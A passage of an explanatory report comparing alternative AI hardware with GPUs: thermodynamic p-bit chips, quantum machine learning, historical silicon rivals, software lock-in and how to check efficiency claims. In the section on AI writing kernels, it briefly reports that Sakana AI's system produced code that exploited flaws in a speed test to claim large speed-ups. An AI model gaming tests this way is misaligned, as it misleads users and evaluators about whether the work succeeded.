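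The estimate is extremely optimistic compared with other hardware. If each of a p-bit's 12 connections counts as one MAC, 2 femtojoules per update is about 12,000 TOPS/W, several hundred times the figures for the analog chips in the second section. Part of the difference is real, because a p-bit adds its inputs as currents, as a crossbar does, but outputs a single bit and so needs no analog-to-digital converter. But the random-bit circuit alone uses about 120,000 times the Landauer limit and 14 times the energy of a bare transistor switch. Extropic's savings come from computing in place with one-bit signals and from replacing the many transistors that digital chips use to imitate randomness, and have little to do with approaching a physical limit.

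The advantage was much smaller on a harder test. To generate small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues had to add an ordinary neural network that translates between images and p-bits. This network was about ten times smaller than the one a conventional generator of equal quality would need, so the whole system used roughly ten times less energy. A tenfold gain would still be valuable, but the conventional network now uses most of the energy and would have to keep shrinking for the p-bits to matter more. The researchers also call it naive to expect a wiring pattern that suits the hardware to scale to arbitrarily complex data by itself.

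Extropic has since sent a larger chip, the Z1, to the factory. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) lists 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, with a sampling rate above 50 MHz and power below 1 watt. Early access is planned for 2027. If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, the chip does 13.5 trillion updates a second, and 1 watt would allow 74 femtojoules for each. The published limits are therefore consistent with the earlier estimate of 2 femtojoules, but also with a figure 37 times higher, which would cut a 10,000-fold gain to about 270-fold.

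The company is also trying to run something closer to a language model. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates that a family of transformer-like models would use over 100 times less energy on Z1 than on an H100. These models differ a lot from ordinary transformers. Each output depends on four inputs instead of thousands, a simpler local operation replaces standard attention, and reprogrammable digital chips do the computations that p-bits cannot.

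The Z1T models do not use the noise for sampling either, but average many readings of the p-bits to recover ordinary numbers. This is slow. For a value between −1 and 1, 100 independent readings leave an error of up to about 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 10,000 readings. The models therefore need low precision, and use 4-bit weights. In *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* (Communications of the ACM), Extropic's chief executive, Guillaume Verdon, puts the practical gain at about 100 times for niche applications and up to 10,000 times in specific cases.

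### Normal Computing and thermodynamic circuits

Normal Computing, a New York startup, began with a different use of noise. When heat shakes a spring at random, the average square of its displacement is proportional to one divided by its stiffness, so measuring the displacement gives the inverse of the stiffness. Measuring a network of connected springs gives the inverse of a whole matrix in the same way. Normal built an electrical version from eight coupled circuits, which *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) calls the first thermodynamic computer to work with continuous values. Natural noise was too weak to drive it, so the researchers added artificial noise, which used energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*. They projected that a larger version would be faster and use less energy than digital hardware.

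Normal's first chip, CN101, carries out random processes in standard digital CMOS, with blocks that run on independent clocks. *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026), by the company's Patrick Coles, reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and six chips together generated small colour images, with results close to a conventional computer's. The colour images took 62 times fewer clock cycles than when the same chips ran the network's layers one after another. Coles does not compare this speed with that of conventional hardware and gives no energy figure. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (ARIA, 2026), from the British research agency that part-funds the work, describes a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency as a target and says it remains unclear how far the approach can scale. Normal's investors include the venture arms of the HBM makers Samsung and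 Micron.

Coles objects to p-bits because users must train new models suited to the hardware, whereas Normal wants to run the models people already use. Jelinčič and colleagues argue that GPUs succeeded in the same way, because researchers designed language models to suit them, and that different hardware would have favoured different models. The argument is reasonable, but developers would have to give up models that work for ones that so far generate small pictures. Normal has turned to language models, and plans to compute inside the memory and tolerate the noise that causes problems in analog chips.

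The largest estimated energy savings in this field come from simulations. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Berkeley Lab, simulated a noise-driven network that turns static into images, and estimated that a physical version would release about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same task. The method in *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) trains the network to reverse a noising process, which also minimises the heat it should emit. Estimates like this cover the ideal physics of the network and leave out the heat from the circuits needed to set it up and read it. Molecular Foundry (2026) reports that simulated thermodynamic neurons recognised 93% of handwritten digits, fewer than Microsoft's optical machine. Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that current designs are only as capable as small digital neural networks from around 1990.

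Quantum Frontier's *We wouldn't build a GPU today* objects that the companies chose the tasks and baselines behind their claims, and that no independent benchmark exists for this kind of hardware. Its author, who has co-written a paper in favour of such chips, calls the estimates "more like goals". Extropic's early-access programme should make independent tests possible in 2027.

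## Can quantum computers speed up machine learning?

Quantum computers run different algorithms from GPUs. Each of their steps takes far longer than a transistor operation, so they can be faster only on problems where they need drastically fewer steps.

### Qubits, errors and logical qubits

A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Squaring an amplitude gives the probability of reading that value. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. For example, an operation called the Hadamard gate turns amplitudes a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A qubit that is certain to read 0 has amplitudes 1 and 0. The gate changes them to about 0.71 and 0.71, which makes 0 and 1 equally likely. A second Hadamard gate changes them back to 1 and 0, because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 cancel.

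Describing n qubits takes up to 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, and a single operation can change all of them. But reading the qubits yields only n ordinary bits and destroys the amplitudes. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the reading, and researchers know how to do this for only a limited set of problems.

Qubits also make errors. On the IBM chip used in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), about one two-qubit operation in 500 fails. A logical qubit spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits so that the machine can find and fix errors. This helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, because the extra qubits also add errors. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d, the code distance,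 measures the size of the code. If p is a twelfth of the threshold, raising d by 2 divides the logical error rate by 12.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured a gain of about that size on Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion quantum computer. Logical qubits made of 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits had error rates of about 550, 38 and 5 per million correction cycles. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, and it is for storing a qubit, which is easier than computing with it.

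Error-correcting codes protect some operations with little overhead, but an ordinary computer can simulate any circuit that uses only those operations. The other operations typically consume specially prepared qubits called magic states, which take substantial computing resources to make reliable. In October 2026, *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced that Google had demonstrated a less resource-intensive method on its own hardware. The method cut errors in these states about 40-fold, to roughly 1 in 10,000, according to *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026).

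### Where the machines stand in late 2026

Companies count qubits and operations in different ways. Infleqtion, an American company, announced 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms, but its code can detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). IBM says its Nighthawk r2 chip supports more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits, and it plans to link two 520-qubit chips in 2027 (Dotson, 2026, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*).

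*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) tested several machines to find the largest random circuit each could run while keeping at least 61% of the ideal signal.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Operations in the largest successful circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
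| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with logical qubits | 98 | 40 | 4.9 |

The logical version did worse because it used a small error-correcting code, chosen for simplicity, whose extra operations introduced more errors than it corrected. Larger codes should reverse this, but they need more qubits than Helios has.

Proctor and colleagues estimate that calculating the energy of FeMoco, a metal cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, would take the equivalent of 340 million operations. That is over 200,000 times what Helios achieved. If physical qubits kept improving at their past rate, they would reach this level without error correction between 2050 and 2070.

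Error correction could make errors rare enough sooner, but it needs much bigger machines. The FeMoco calculation uses 1,459 logical qubits and a billion of the hardest operations, which gives more than a trillion opportunities for an error. If each increase in code distance kept cutting the error rate twelvefold, seven more increases would be enough. Each logical qubit would then need 661 physical qubits, or about a million in total, not counting those that make magic states.

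Quantum computers can already do some tasks that classical computers struggle to reproduce. Martiel and colleagues drew about 1,400 samples from a 64-qubit circuit in 14 minutes and judged the task infeasible for current classical methods. They discarded more than 99.9% of the runs because of detected errors. Other researchers had simulated an earlier version of the experiment in about 159 GPU-hours. The samples are random strings with no known use in machine learning.

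### Solving equations, and the data-loading problem

Much of the enthusiasm for quantum machine learning dates from 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm, now called HHL, for the matrix equation Ax = b, the same kind of problem that Peking University's analog chip solves. HHL stores the unknowns as amplitudes, so 20 qubits can hold about a million of them. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, while ordinary methods need at least one step per unknown.

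In 2015 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the conditions for this speed-up. The machine must load b quickly and look up many entries of A at once, in superposition. The answer must not be too sensitive to small errors in the data, and the user must want only a summary of x, since reading a million amplitudes would take at least a million runs.

Loading data fast enough is the hardest condition for AI to meet. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each completing an operation in 10 microseconds. If loading one bit takes one operation, the machine loads a billion bits a second, one ten-thousandth the rate of the classical chip in the paper's comparison. At that speed, loading the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take 19 minutes. At an H100's memory bandwidth, reading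 them would take 0.04 seconds. The quantum computer would also have to reload the weights for every run, because reading the result destroys the stored state.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that looks up many stored entries at once, could in theory avoid this. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem themselves.

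A quantum algorithm for recommending films or products appeared exponentially faster than any classical one until 2018, when Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential advantage. The quantum algorithm assumed that the matrix of user preferences was stored in a data structure that made loading easy. Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick rows of the matrix at random, favoring rows with larger values. A small sample of rows then approximates the whole matrix well enough to make recommendations. The survey *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) reports that Tang and others extended this approach to other quantum algorithms, including one for finding the main patterns in a dataset.

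Quantum computers retain some advantage over these classical algorithms. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) describes this advantage as polynomial, meaning that the number of steps a classical computer needs is a fixed power of the number a quantum computer needs. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) finds that the fourth-power gap in linear algebra is tight, so better classical algorithms cannot close it in general. A gap of that size could still be useful if the data-loading problem were solved.

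HHL has moved from theory to small experiments. In 2026, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran it on error-corrected logical qubits, along with an optimisation algorithm that used up to 12 such qubits. The researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the full computation (Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*).

### Search and the break-even point

Many other proposals, including some for speeding up parts of training, use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. Every possibility starts with an amplitude of 1/√N, and each step adds roughly 2/√N to the amplitude of the correct one. For a million possibilities, the algorithm takes about 785 steps, compared with an average of 500,000 checks on an ordinary computer.

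Suppose each check takes time t_c on a classical chip and t_q on a quantum computer. Searching N possibilities then takes N × t_c on the classical chip and √N × t_q on the quantum computer. These times are equal when N = (t_q/t_c)². A quantum computer that is a million times slower per check is therefore faster overall only if the search covers more than a trillion possibilities.

The table below applies this formula to an H100, which does about 417 trillion 16-bit MACs a second. It assumes that each check is a single 16-bit multiplication, which takes a quantum computer 200 steps by Hoefler and colleagues' method. Their future machine could work on 21 multiplications at a time. The other two rows use the measured speeds above and generously count each measured operation as one step.

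| Quantum machine | Multiplications per second | Break-even N | Time needed at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoefler's future machine | 10,500 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 44 days |
| Willow, if it made no errors | 100,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| Helios with logical qubits | 0.025 | 2.9 × 10³² | 22 billion years |

To run for 12 hours, Google's quantum chip Willow would have to perform about 800 billion operations in a row, but it can perform only 216. Correcting its errors would take many physical operations for each logical one, which would make it much slower.

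In practice, each check takes far more than one multiplication, and buyers have more than one GPU. Against 1,000 H100s, the break-even time for Hoefler's future quantum computer rises from 44 days to about 120 years. Adding quantum computers helps less than adding GPUs, because splitting a Grover search among 1,000 quantum computers makes it only about 32 times faster.

Hoefler and colleagues compared a quantum computer with a specialised classical chip slightly faster than an H100, and calculated how many 16-bit operations each check could use if the quantum computer had to beat the chip within two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit was 0.2, less than one operation. It was about 45,800 with a cubic speed-up and 2.8 million with a fourth-power one. They conclude that useful quantum algorithms need at least a cubic or fourth-power speed-up. Faster hardware probably will not change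 this much, since quantum operations are unlikely to speed up, according to the workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025).

The same calculation applies to language models. Training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ MACs. Nobody has found a quadratic speed-up for the entire run, but even with one, Hoefler's future machine would take more than five years. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could do all those MACs in under a week at peak speed.

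### Trainable circuits

Trainable quantum circuits are an attempt to use smaller quantum computers. Each circuit rotates its qubits by adjustable angles, which act as weights. An ordinary computer reads the output and adjusts the angles, and the process repeats.

Training a large quantum circuit often fails because changing any one of its adjustable angles barely affects the output. In many circuits, the typical effect shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Measurement results are random, so detecting an effect of size δ takes about 1/δ² runs. If the typical effect is 2^(−n/2), a circuit with n = 50 qubits needs about 10¹⁵ runs to find the slope for one angle. At a million runs a second, that would take about 36 years. Designers can avoid this problem by restricting the circuit, but many of the restricted circuits are easy to simulate on an ordinary computer.

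Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement, the quantum link between qubits, often left the results as good or better, which suggests the quantum part contributed little. The team simulated circuits of at most 18 qubits, so the study is weak evidence about much larger ones.

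Selective publication can explain why the literature on quantum machine learning looks more promising than the technology. Bowles and colleagues found 55 relevant papers, of which about 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one and only three found that it did not. They show how this could happen without dishonesty. Suppose quantum models average 55% accuracy and classical ones 65%. If each research group tries 20 quantum designs and publishes only the best, the published quantum average is 74%.

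### An advantage in memory

The strongest recent result in favour of quantum machine learning is about memory, not speed. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can learn to classify data, or find its main pattern, in cases where a classical machine would need exponentially more memory. The proof does not depend on unproven assumptions about what classical computers can do.

One method loads data without storing it. The machine uses each example to rotate the quantum state slightly, then discards the example. Together, the rotations approximate the data lookup that algorithms like HHL require. The method needs a lot of data, because ten times as many lookups require a hundred times as many examples.

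For film reviews and genetic data from single cells, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. But even a million times as many is only 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each and fit on any phone. The advantage would matter only for data too large for a data centre's memory, and the quantum computer would still have to process all of that data. At one example every 10 microseconds, 10¹⁵ examples would take about 300 years, unless the hardware could apply many rotations at once. Zhao and colleagues think this might be possible, but they also say that classical computers with enough memory may be faster in practice.

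*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) adds that the quantum state must survive the whole data stream and that the hardware must accept new data mid-run. Markidis tested a version for current machines, which prepares the circuits in advance, by matching related DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too long for present hardware, and preparing them in advance gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

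### Where quantum computers are likely to help

Quantum chemistry avoids most of these problems. The input is short, consisting of the types and positions of a molecule's atoms, and the output can be a single number, such as its energy. The computation in between is hard because the electrons' joint state can take exponentially many amplitudes to describe, but qubits can represent that state directly. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications. Code-breaking also combines a small input with a huge computation. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical gains in such fields will take between a billion and a trillion operations.

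There is also good theoretical evidence that quantum computers have an advantage in simulating physics. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a proof that they can efficiently find the states a quantum system settles into as it cools. Ordinary computers cannot do this unless they can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, which most experts doubt.

Data from quantum sensors is another good candidate because it is already quantum, which avoids the data-loading problem. An ordinary experiment measures each quantum state as it arrives and keeps only the readings. A quantum computer could store two copies of the state and measure them together, which reveals relationships that separate measurements would miss. For some properties, this exponentially reduces the number of experiments needed. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with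 40 qubits on a Google processor.

Training a language model is close to the opposite of the kind of task that suits a quantum computer. The training data is ordinary text, the billions of resulting weights have to be read out accurately enough to use, and the arithmetic splits easily across thousands of GPUs. Quantum computers could still contribute to AI for science. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using them to generate data about molecules and materials that classical computers cannot calculate, then training ordinary models on that data, which would still be done on GPUs.

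## Why have earlier rivals to digital silicon lost?

Today's superconducting, optical and analog machines have predecessors from as early as the 1950s. Large companies and governments paid for several of them, and some of the hardware worked, but none displaced digital silicon.

### IBM's superconducting computers

IBM tried twice to build a computer from superconductors. The first attempt, which had about 100 staff by the end of 1956, used the cryotron, a switch made of one superconducting wire wound around another. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), in *Superconductivity at IBM*, write that the attempt failed because IBM could not make the circuits reliably, and that by 1965 other kinds of memory looked cheaper and faster.

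The second attempt used Josephson junctions, the switches that superconducting startups still use. It grew from one researcher's work in the mid-1960s to about 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s (Mody, 2016, *Between research and development*). The US National Security Agency, which wanted faster code-breaking, paid about a quarter of the cost.

In 1980 an internal IBM study estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip drawing the same power. It also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits further than anyone had expected without overheating them, and that Josephson gates occasionally failed to reset between clock cycles. Twelve of 15 task force members voted to cancel the project, but IBM gave it two more years under a new manager. A second study in 1983 was much less favorable, finding that fixing the reset problem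 would slow the circuits and that the memory cells looked hard to shrink. IBM cancelled the project that September, after spending roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars. Mody found that veterans of the project still disagree about whether memory, the reset problem or silicon's progress was decisive. A Japanese government programme that ran from 1981 to 1989 ended the same way.

### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

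Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, bet on gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that allowed higher clock speeds than the silicon of the time. He began the Cray-3 in 1983 and took it to a new company, Cray Computer Corporation, in 1989. Gallium arsenide is brittle, and few factories could work with it. *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11* (Smith, 1995) reports that the company ended up acquiring its own foundry and using special robots to assemble the tightly packed processors.

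The Cray-3 worked. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) borrowed one in 1993, and NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* gives its clock speed as 480 MHz, the fastest of any supercomputer at the time. But Seymour Cray's former company released a conventional machine with similar performance at about the same time, and the intelligence agencies he had counted on as customers bought it instead. Smaller supercomputers built from mass-produced microprocessors were also selling for a few tens of thousands of dollars per processor, compared with a couple of million for traditional designs.

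Cray Computer Corporation filed for bankruptcy in March 1995 without having sold a Cray-3. Its *Form 10-Q* (1995) lists $357.7 million in research and development spending since 1983. In 2000, ordinary silicon processors for personal computers reached 1 GHz, twice the Cray-3's clock speed.

### Bell Labs and optical computing

In 1990 AT&T's Bell Labs demonstrated an experimental processor that used light for switching. Its designer, Alan Huang, predicted that by the end of the decade supercomputers might use more optical components than electronic ones and run at least 100 times faster. The prototype had no permanent memory and could only count, according to Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light*. A Bell Labs status report, *Optical Digital Computers* (1990), describes arrays of 6 by 8 switches that could run at 2 GHz, but this took so much laser power that the team could not drive a large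 array at that speed.

By 2000, computer clock speeds had risen nearly 100-fold without optical switches, according to Communications of the ACM. Even if Huang had met his target on schedule, his machine would have had little or no advantage. An aerospace researcher quoted in Time said optical computers would have to be 10 to 100 times better than electronic ones to justify retooling.

Huang also expected about 30% of supercomputers to have optical connections by 1995. That was too early, but he was partly right about the direction, as light now carries data between chips in AI data centres. Optics succeeded there because it only had to replace wires.

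### Intel's analog neural chip

Intel's ETANN, announced in 1989, looks very much like a modern analog in-memory chip. It stored 10,240 weights as charge in its memory cells. In *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer*, Thorson, Warthman and Holler put the precision of the weights at 6 bits or better. They used the chip to build a musical instrument, and predicted in 1993 that within a decade neural networks would probably be more common in hardware than in software.

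Neural networks had few practical uses at the time, so almost nobody needed Intel's neural chip. The Computer History Museum quotes the columnist John Dvorak: "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Intel's next neural chip, the Ni1000, was entirely digital (Tech Monitor).

Digital neural chips failed in those years too. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, lists more than a dozen neural machines, some digital and some analog, from companies including Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments. Low precision was a known weakness of the analog machines, but it cannot explain why the digital ones disappeared. The lack of a market probably mattered more.

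Digital circuits have since become far more energy-efficient than ETANN. WikiChip's *ETANN* gives a speed of 2 billion connections a second and average power of 1.5 watts, or 750 pJ per MAC. At peak speed, the fastest version of the H100 uses about 1.4 pJ per 16-bit MAC, counting the whole chip's power, which is about 1/530 as much.

### Lisp machines

Symbolics, founded in 1980 by a group mostly from MIT's AI laboratory, sold computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. The design had advantages. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, cite a test program that took 160 bits of machine code on an early Lisp machine, compared with 576 bits on the PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer.

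Symbolics made computers designed to run Lisp, and its product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Dan Weinreb, a co-founder, explains why in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Programmers found ways to run Lisp on ordinary workstations that were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Those workstations also ran a growing body of Unix software, which programmers could move from one maker's machine to another's. Workstation makers could buy ever faster processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM, while Symbolics had to design its own. Only one outside company ever built a major product that ran solely on Symbolics machines.

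Technology was not the only cause. Interest in AI collapsed in the late 1980s, and the US military cut research funding. Weinreb also describes management conflicts and expensive leases on offices the company did not need.

### How long a lead lasts

Most of these rivals lost because silicon kept improving while they were being developed. If a new machine is L times faster than today's silicon, and silicon doubles in speed every D years, the lead lasts D × log₂L years. With a doubling every two years, IBM's threefold to sixfold lead would last about three to five years, and IBM had already been working on Josephson circuits for more than 15 years. In Huang's case, a 100-fold rise in ten years means a doubling about every 18 months, so a 100-fold lead lasts ten years.

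Silicon improved quickly partly because large sales of ordinary computers paid for each new generation of chips. Makers of supercomputers and Lisp machines could not match that spending. The rivals also needed new manufacturing methods, which take years to become reliable.

The pattern may be weaker today. Transistors stopped getting much faster in about 2005, when shrinking them no longer cut their power use enough to allow higher clock speeds. GPUs still improve quickly, but *AI-on-Chip Systems* attributes much of the recent progress in AI chips to better designs, numbers with fewer bits and advanced packaging. Rivals can adopt some of those improvements, which makes it a little easier for them to catch up.

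### The hardware lottery

These examples are all failures, so they make silicon's dominance look more inevitable than it was. The GPU displaced an incumbent, the ordinary processor (CPU), for neural networks.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the gradients used to train neural networks, by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. Convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition, used it by 1989. Yet deep networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s, largely because CPUs were badly suited to multiplying large matrices.

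GPUs solved this problem by accident. The video game market had paid for their development, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that the same parallel circuits could train neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats with a paper a year later that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The neural chips of the 1990s had no comparable consumer market to fund them until AI researchers needed them.

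After that, models and chips adapted to each other. The transformer, introduced in 2017, could process all the words of a training text at once. Earlier language models had to process them in order, which left much of a GPU idle. In the same year, Nvidia added circuits to its GPUs that only multiply matrices, and the two changes made each other more valuable.

Hooker's evidence that this now holds back new ideas is weaker. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 whose unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This shows that unusual ideas are harder to test, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on different hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

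The hardware lottery affects some alternative machines more than others. Analog and photonic chips can in principle run models that people already use, although attention is difficult to run on them. Researchers have to develop new models for spiking and p-bit machines, and they do so on GPUs that run those models poorly.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, lets programmers use the company's GPUs for general computing. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free programming library, which breaks the model into operations such as matrix multiplication. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. Nvidia and outside programmers have spent almost two decades tuning kernels for CUDA.

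A new chip needs its own kernels, the routines that carry out each operation, and PyTorch's developers counted more than 2,000 operations in 2022. They proposed reducing these to about 250 basic ones, from which software could build the rest. Compilers also help by generating kernels automatically and merging several operations into one, so that the chip reads from memory less often. But making kernels run fast is slow work. A kernel can give the right answer and still run at a tenth of the chip's potential speed because it fetches data in the wrong order.

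Switching to unconventional chips also takes work. In *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, Peddie says that users of photonic chips would have to rewrite software, check that the results are precise enough, and redesign how they deploy models. He adds that no photonic company has solved these problems at scale, although the startups Q.ANT and Arago stress that their chips work with PyTorch.

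### Why some newcomers succeeded

CUDA has not kept out every competitor. Google started its TPU project in 2013 and was using the chips in its data centres by 2015. Google's 2017 paper on the first TPU reported that the chip ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time. Google didn't need outside buyers, because its own services used the chips and its engineers controlled the software. Outside customers came later, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs.

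Cerebras and Groq had no such internal customer and relied on investors for years. Their on-chip memory gives them an advantage in speed for individual users. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Groq's technology went to Nvidia, which now uses it as a coprocessor beside its Rubin GPUs. Peddie reports that each Groq chip has only 500 megabytes of memory but can read it at 150 trillion bytes a second. A rack of 256 chips therefore holds 128 gigabytes, enough for at most 256 billion 4-bit weights with no room for anything else.

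All three companies built digital chips in standard CMOS. They could buy each new generation of manufacturing from a foundry, as Nvidia does, so silicon's progress helped them instead of eroding their lead. Their chips also ran the same models as GPUs and gave predictable results. The Cray-3 and IBM's Josephson computer had neither shared manufacturing nor a large existing market. Among today's alternatives, digital in-memory chips and EnCharge's design, which needs no unusual materials, are most like the three companies' chips.

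Groq's outcome also suggests that a new kind of chip is more likely to enter data centres alongside GPUs than to replace them. A coprocessor needs fewer kernels because the GPU can run the rest.

### Can AI rewrite the software?

AI that writes code could make it much cheaper to move software to new chips, but early results were mixed. KernelBench, published in February 2025, tested how well language models could write fast GPU kernels for 250 tasks, and the best models matched PyTorch's normal speed in fewer than 20% of cases. In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI said its system had sped up some CUDA kernels by 10 to 100 times. Users soon found that some of the system's code had exploited flaws in the speed test, and the company acknowledged the problem.

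Google DeepMind had better results that May with AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with automatic testing. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. Coding models have improved greatly since then. In January 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had moved a set of CUDA kernels to ROCm, AMD's equivalent, in about 30 minutes. This is an unusually easy case, because AMD designed ROCm to resemble CUDA closely, and the developer gave little information about how fast the new kernels ran. Even so, the software barrier between digital chips is clearly falling.

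AI will probably reduce the work of writing software more slowly for analog and photonic chips than for digital ones. An AI system can improve a digital kernel by running it thousands of times and comparing the output with a known correct answer. On a noisy chip, the output differs slightly between runs and between chips, so the system has to judge whether an error comes from the code or the hardware, and whether the model being run can tolerate it. AI systems also have much less existing code for these chips to learn from, and some of the machines are not yet available to test on.

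AI tools that make programming cheaper would have helped Symbolics, which lost partly because little software ran on its machines. They would have helped IBM's Josephson computer and the Cray-3 much less, because the main problems there were manufacturing and the speed of competitors. Nvidia can use the same tools to make its own kernels faster.

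## How far can performance claims be trusted, and when could a new kind of chip matter?

IBM's Josephson engineers and Alan Huang of Bell Labs compared future machines with the silicon chips of their own day. Companies developing new AI chips still do this, usually with a single figure in TOPS/W. In *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) plot published photonic prototypes against GPUs and find that the results differ by orders of magnitude, even between similar designs. They attribute these differences more to the assumptions behind the figures than to the hardware. Some teams leave out the lasers, the data converters or the circuits that keep the chip calibrated.

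### Checking a claim

A chip reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic circuit always has work, but on real jobs the circuits wait for data. *System-Level Performance Modeling of Photonic In-Memory Computing* (Arockiaraj, Wijeratne and colleagues, 2026) models a small photonic array with memory access and conversion included. The array sustained 0.9 to 1.5 trillion operations a second across three scientific calculations. The problem can grow with size. According to *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026), the layout of a machine with 64 processing elements affects memory traffic only modestly, but a bad layout of 1,024 elements can multiply that traffic by orders of magnitude.

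The energy efficiency of the matrix core, the part that does the multiplying, is also a poor guide to the efficiency of the whole machine. Suppose the core uses half of a machine's energy, and a new core does the same work with a hundredth of the energy. The machine now uses 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of its former energy, which makes it 1/0.505 = 1.98 times as efficient. Even a core that used no energy would only double the machine's efficiency. If the original core had used 95% of the energy, the same hundredfold improvement would make the machine about 17 times as efficient.

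Equipment outside the GPUs also limits how much a better chip can save. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs. Switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that, and cooling and power losses add another 40% at peak. The data centre therefore draws 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total. If the matrix core uses half of each GPU's power, making it 100 times as efficient would make the whole data centre about 1.4 times as efficient, assuming cooling and power losses shrink in proportion. If they stayed the same, the data centre would be 1.25 times as efficient.

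A more energy-efficient chip may also save little money. With all those overheads, an H100 running continuously for five years accounts for about 75,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $6,000 at 8 cents each. Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000. A rival that halved the electricity bill but cost 12% more to buy would save nothing. Efficiency is worth much more where a site cannot get more power, because it then determines how many chips the site can run.

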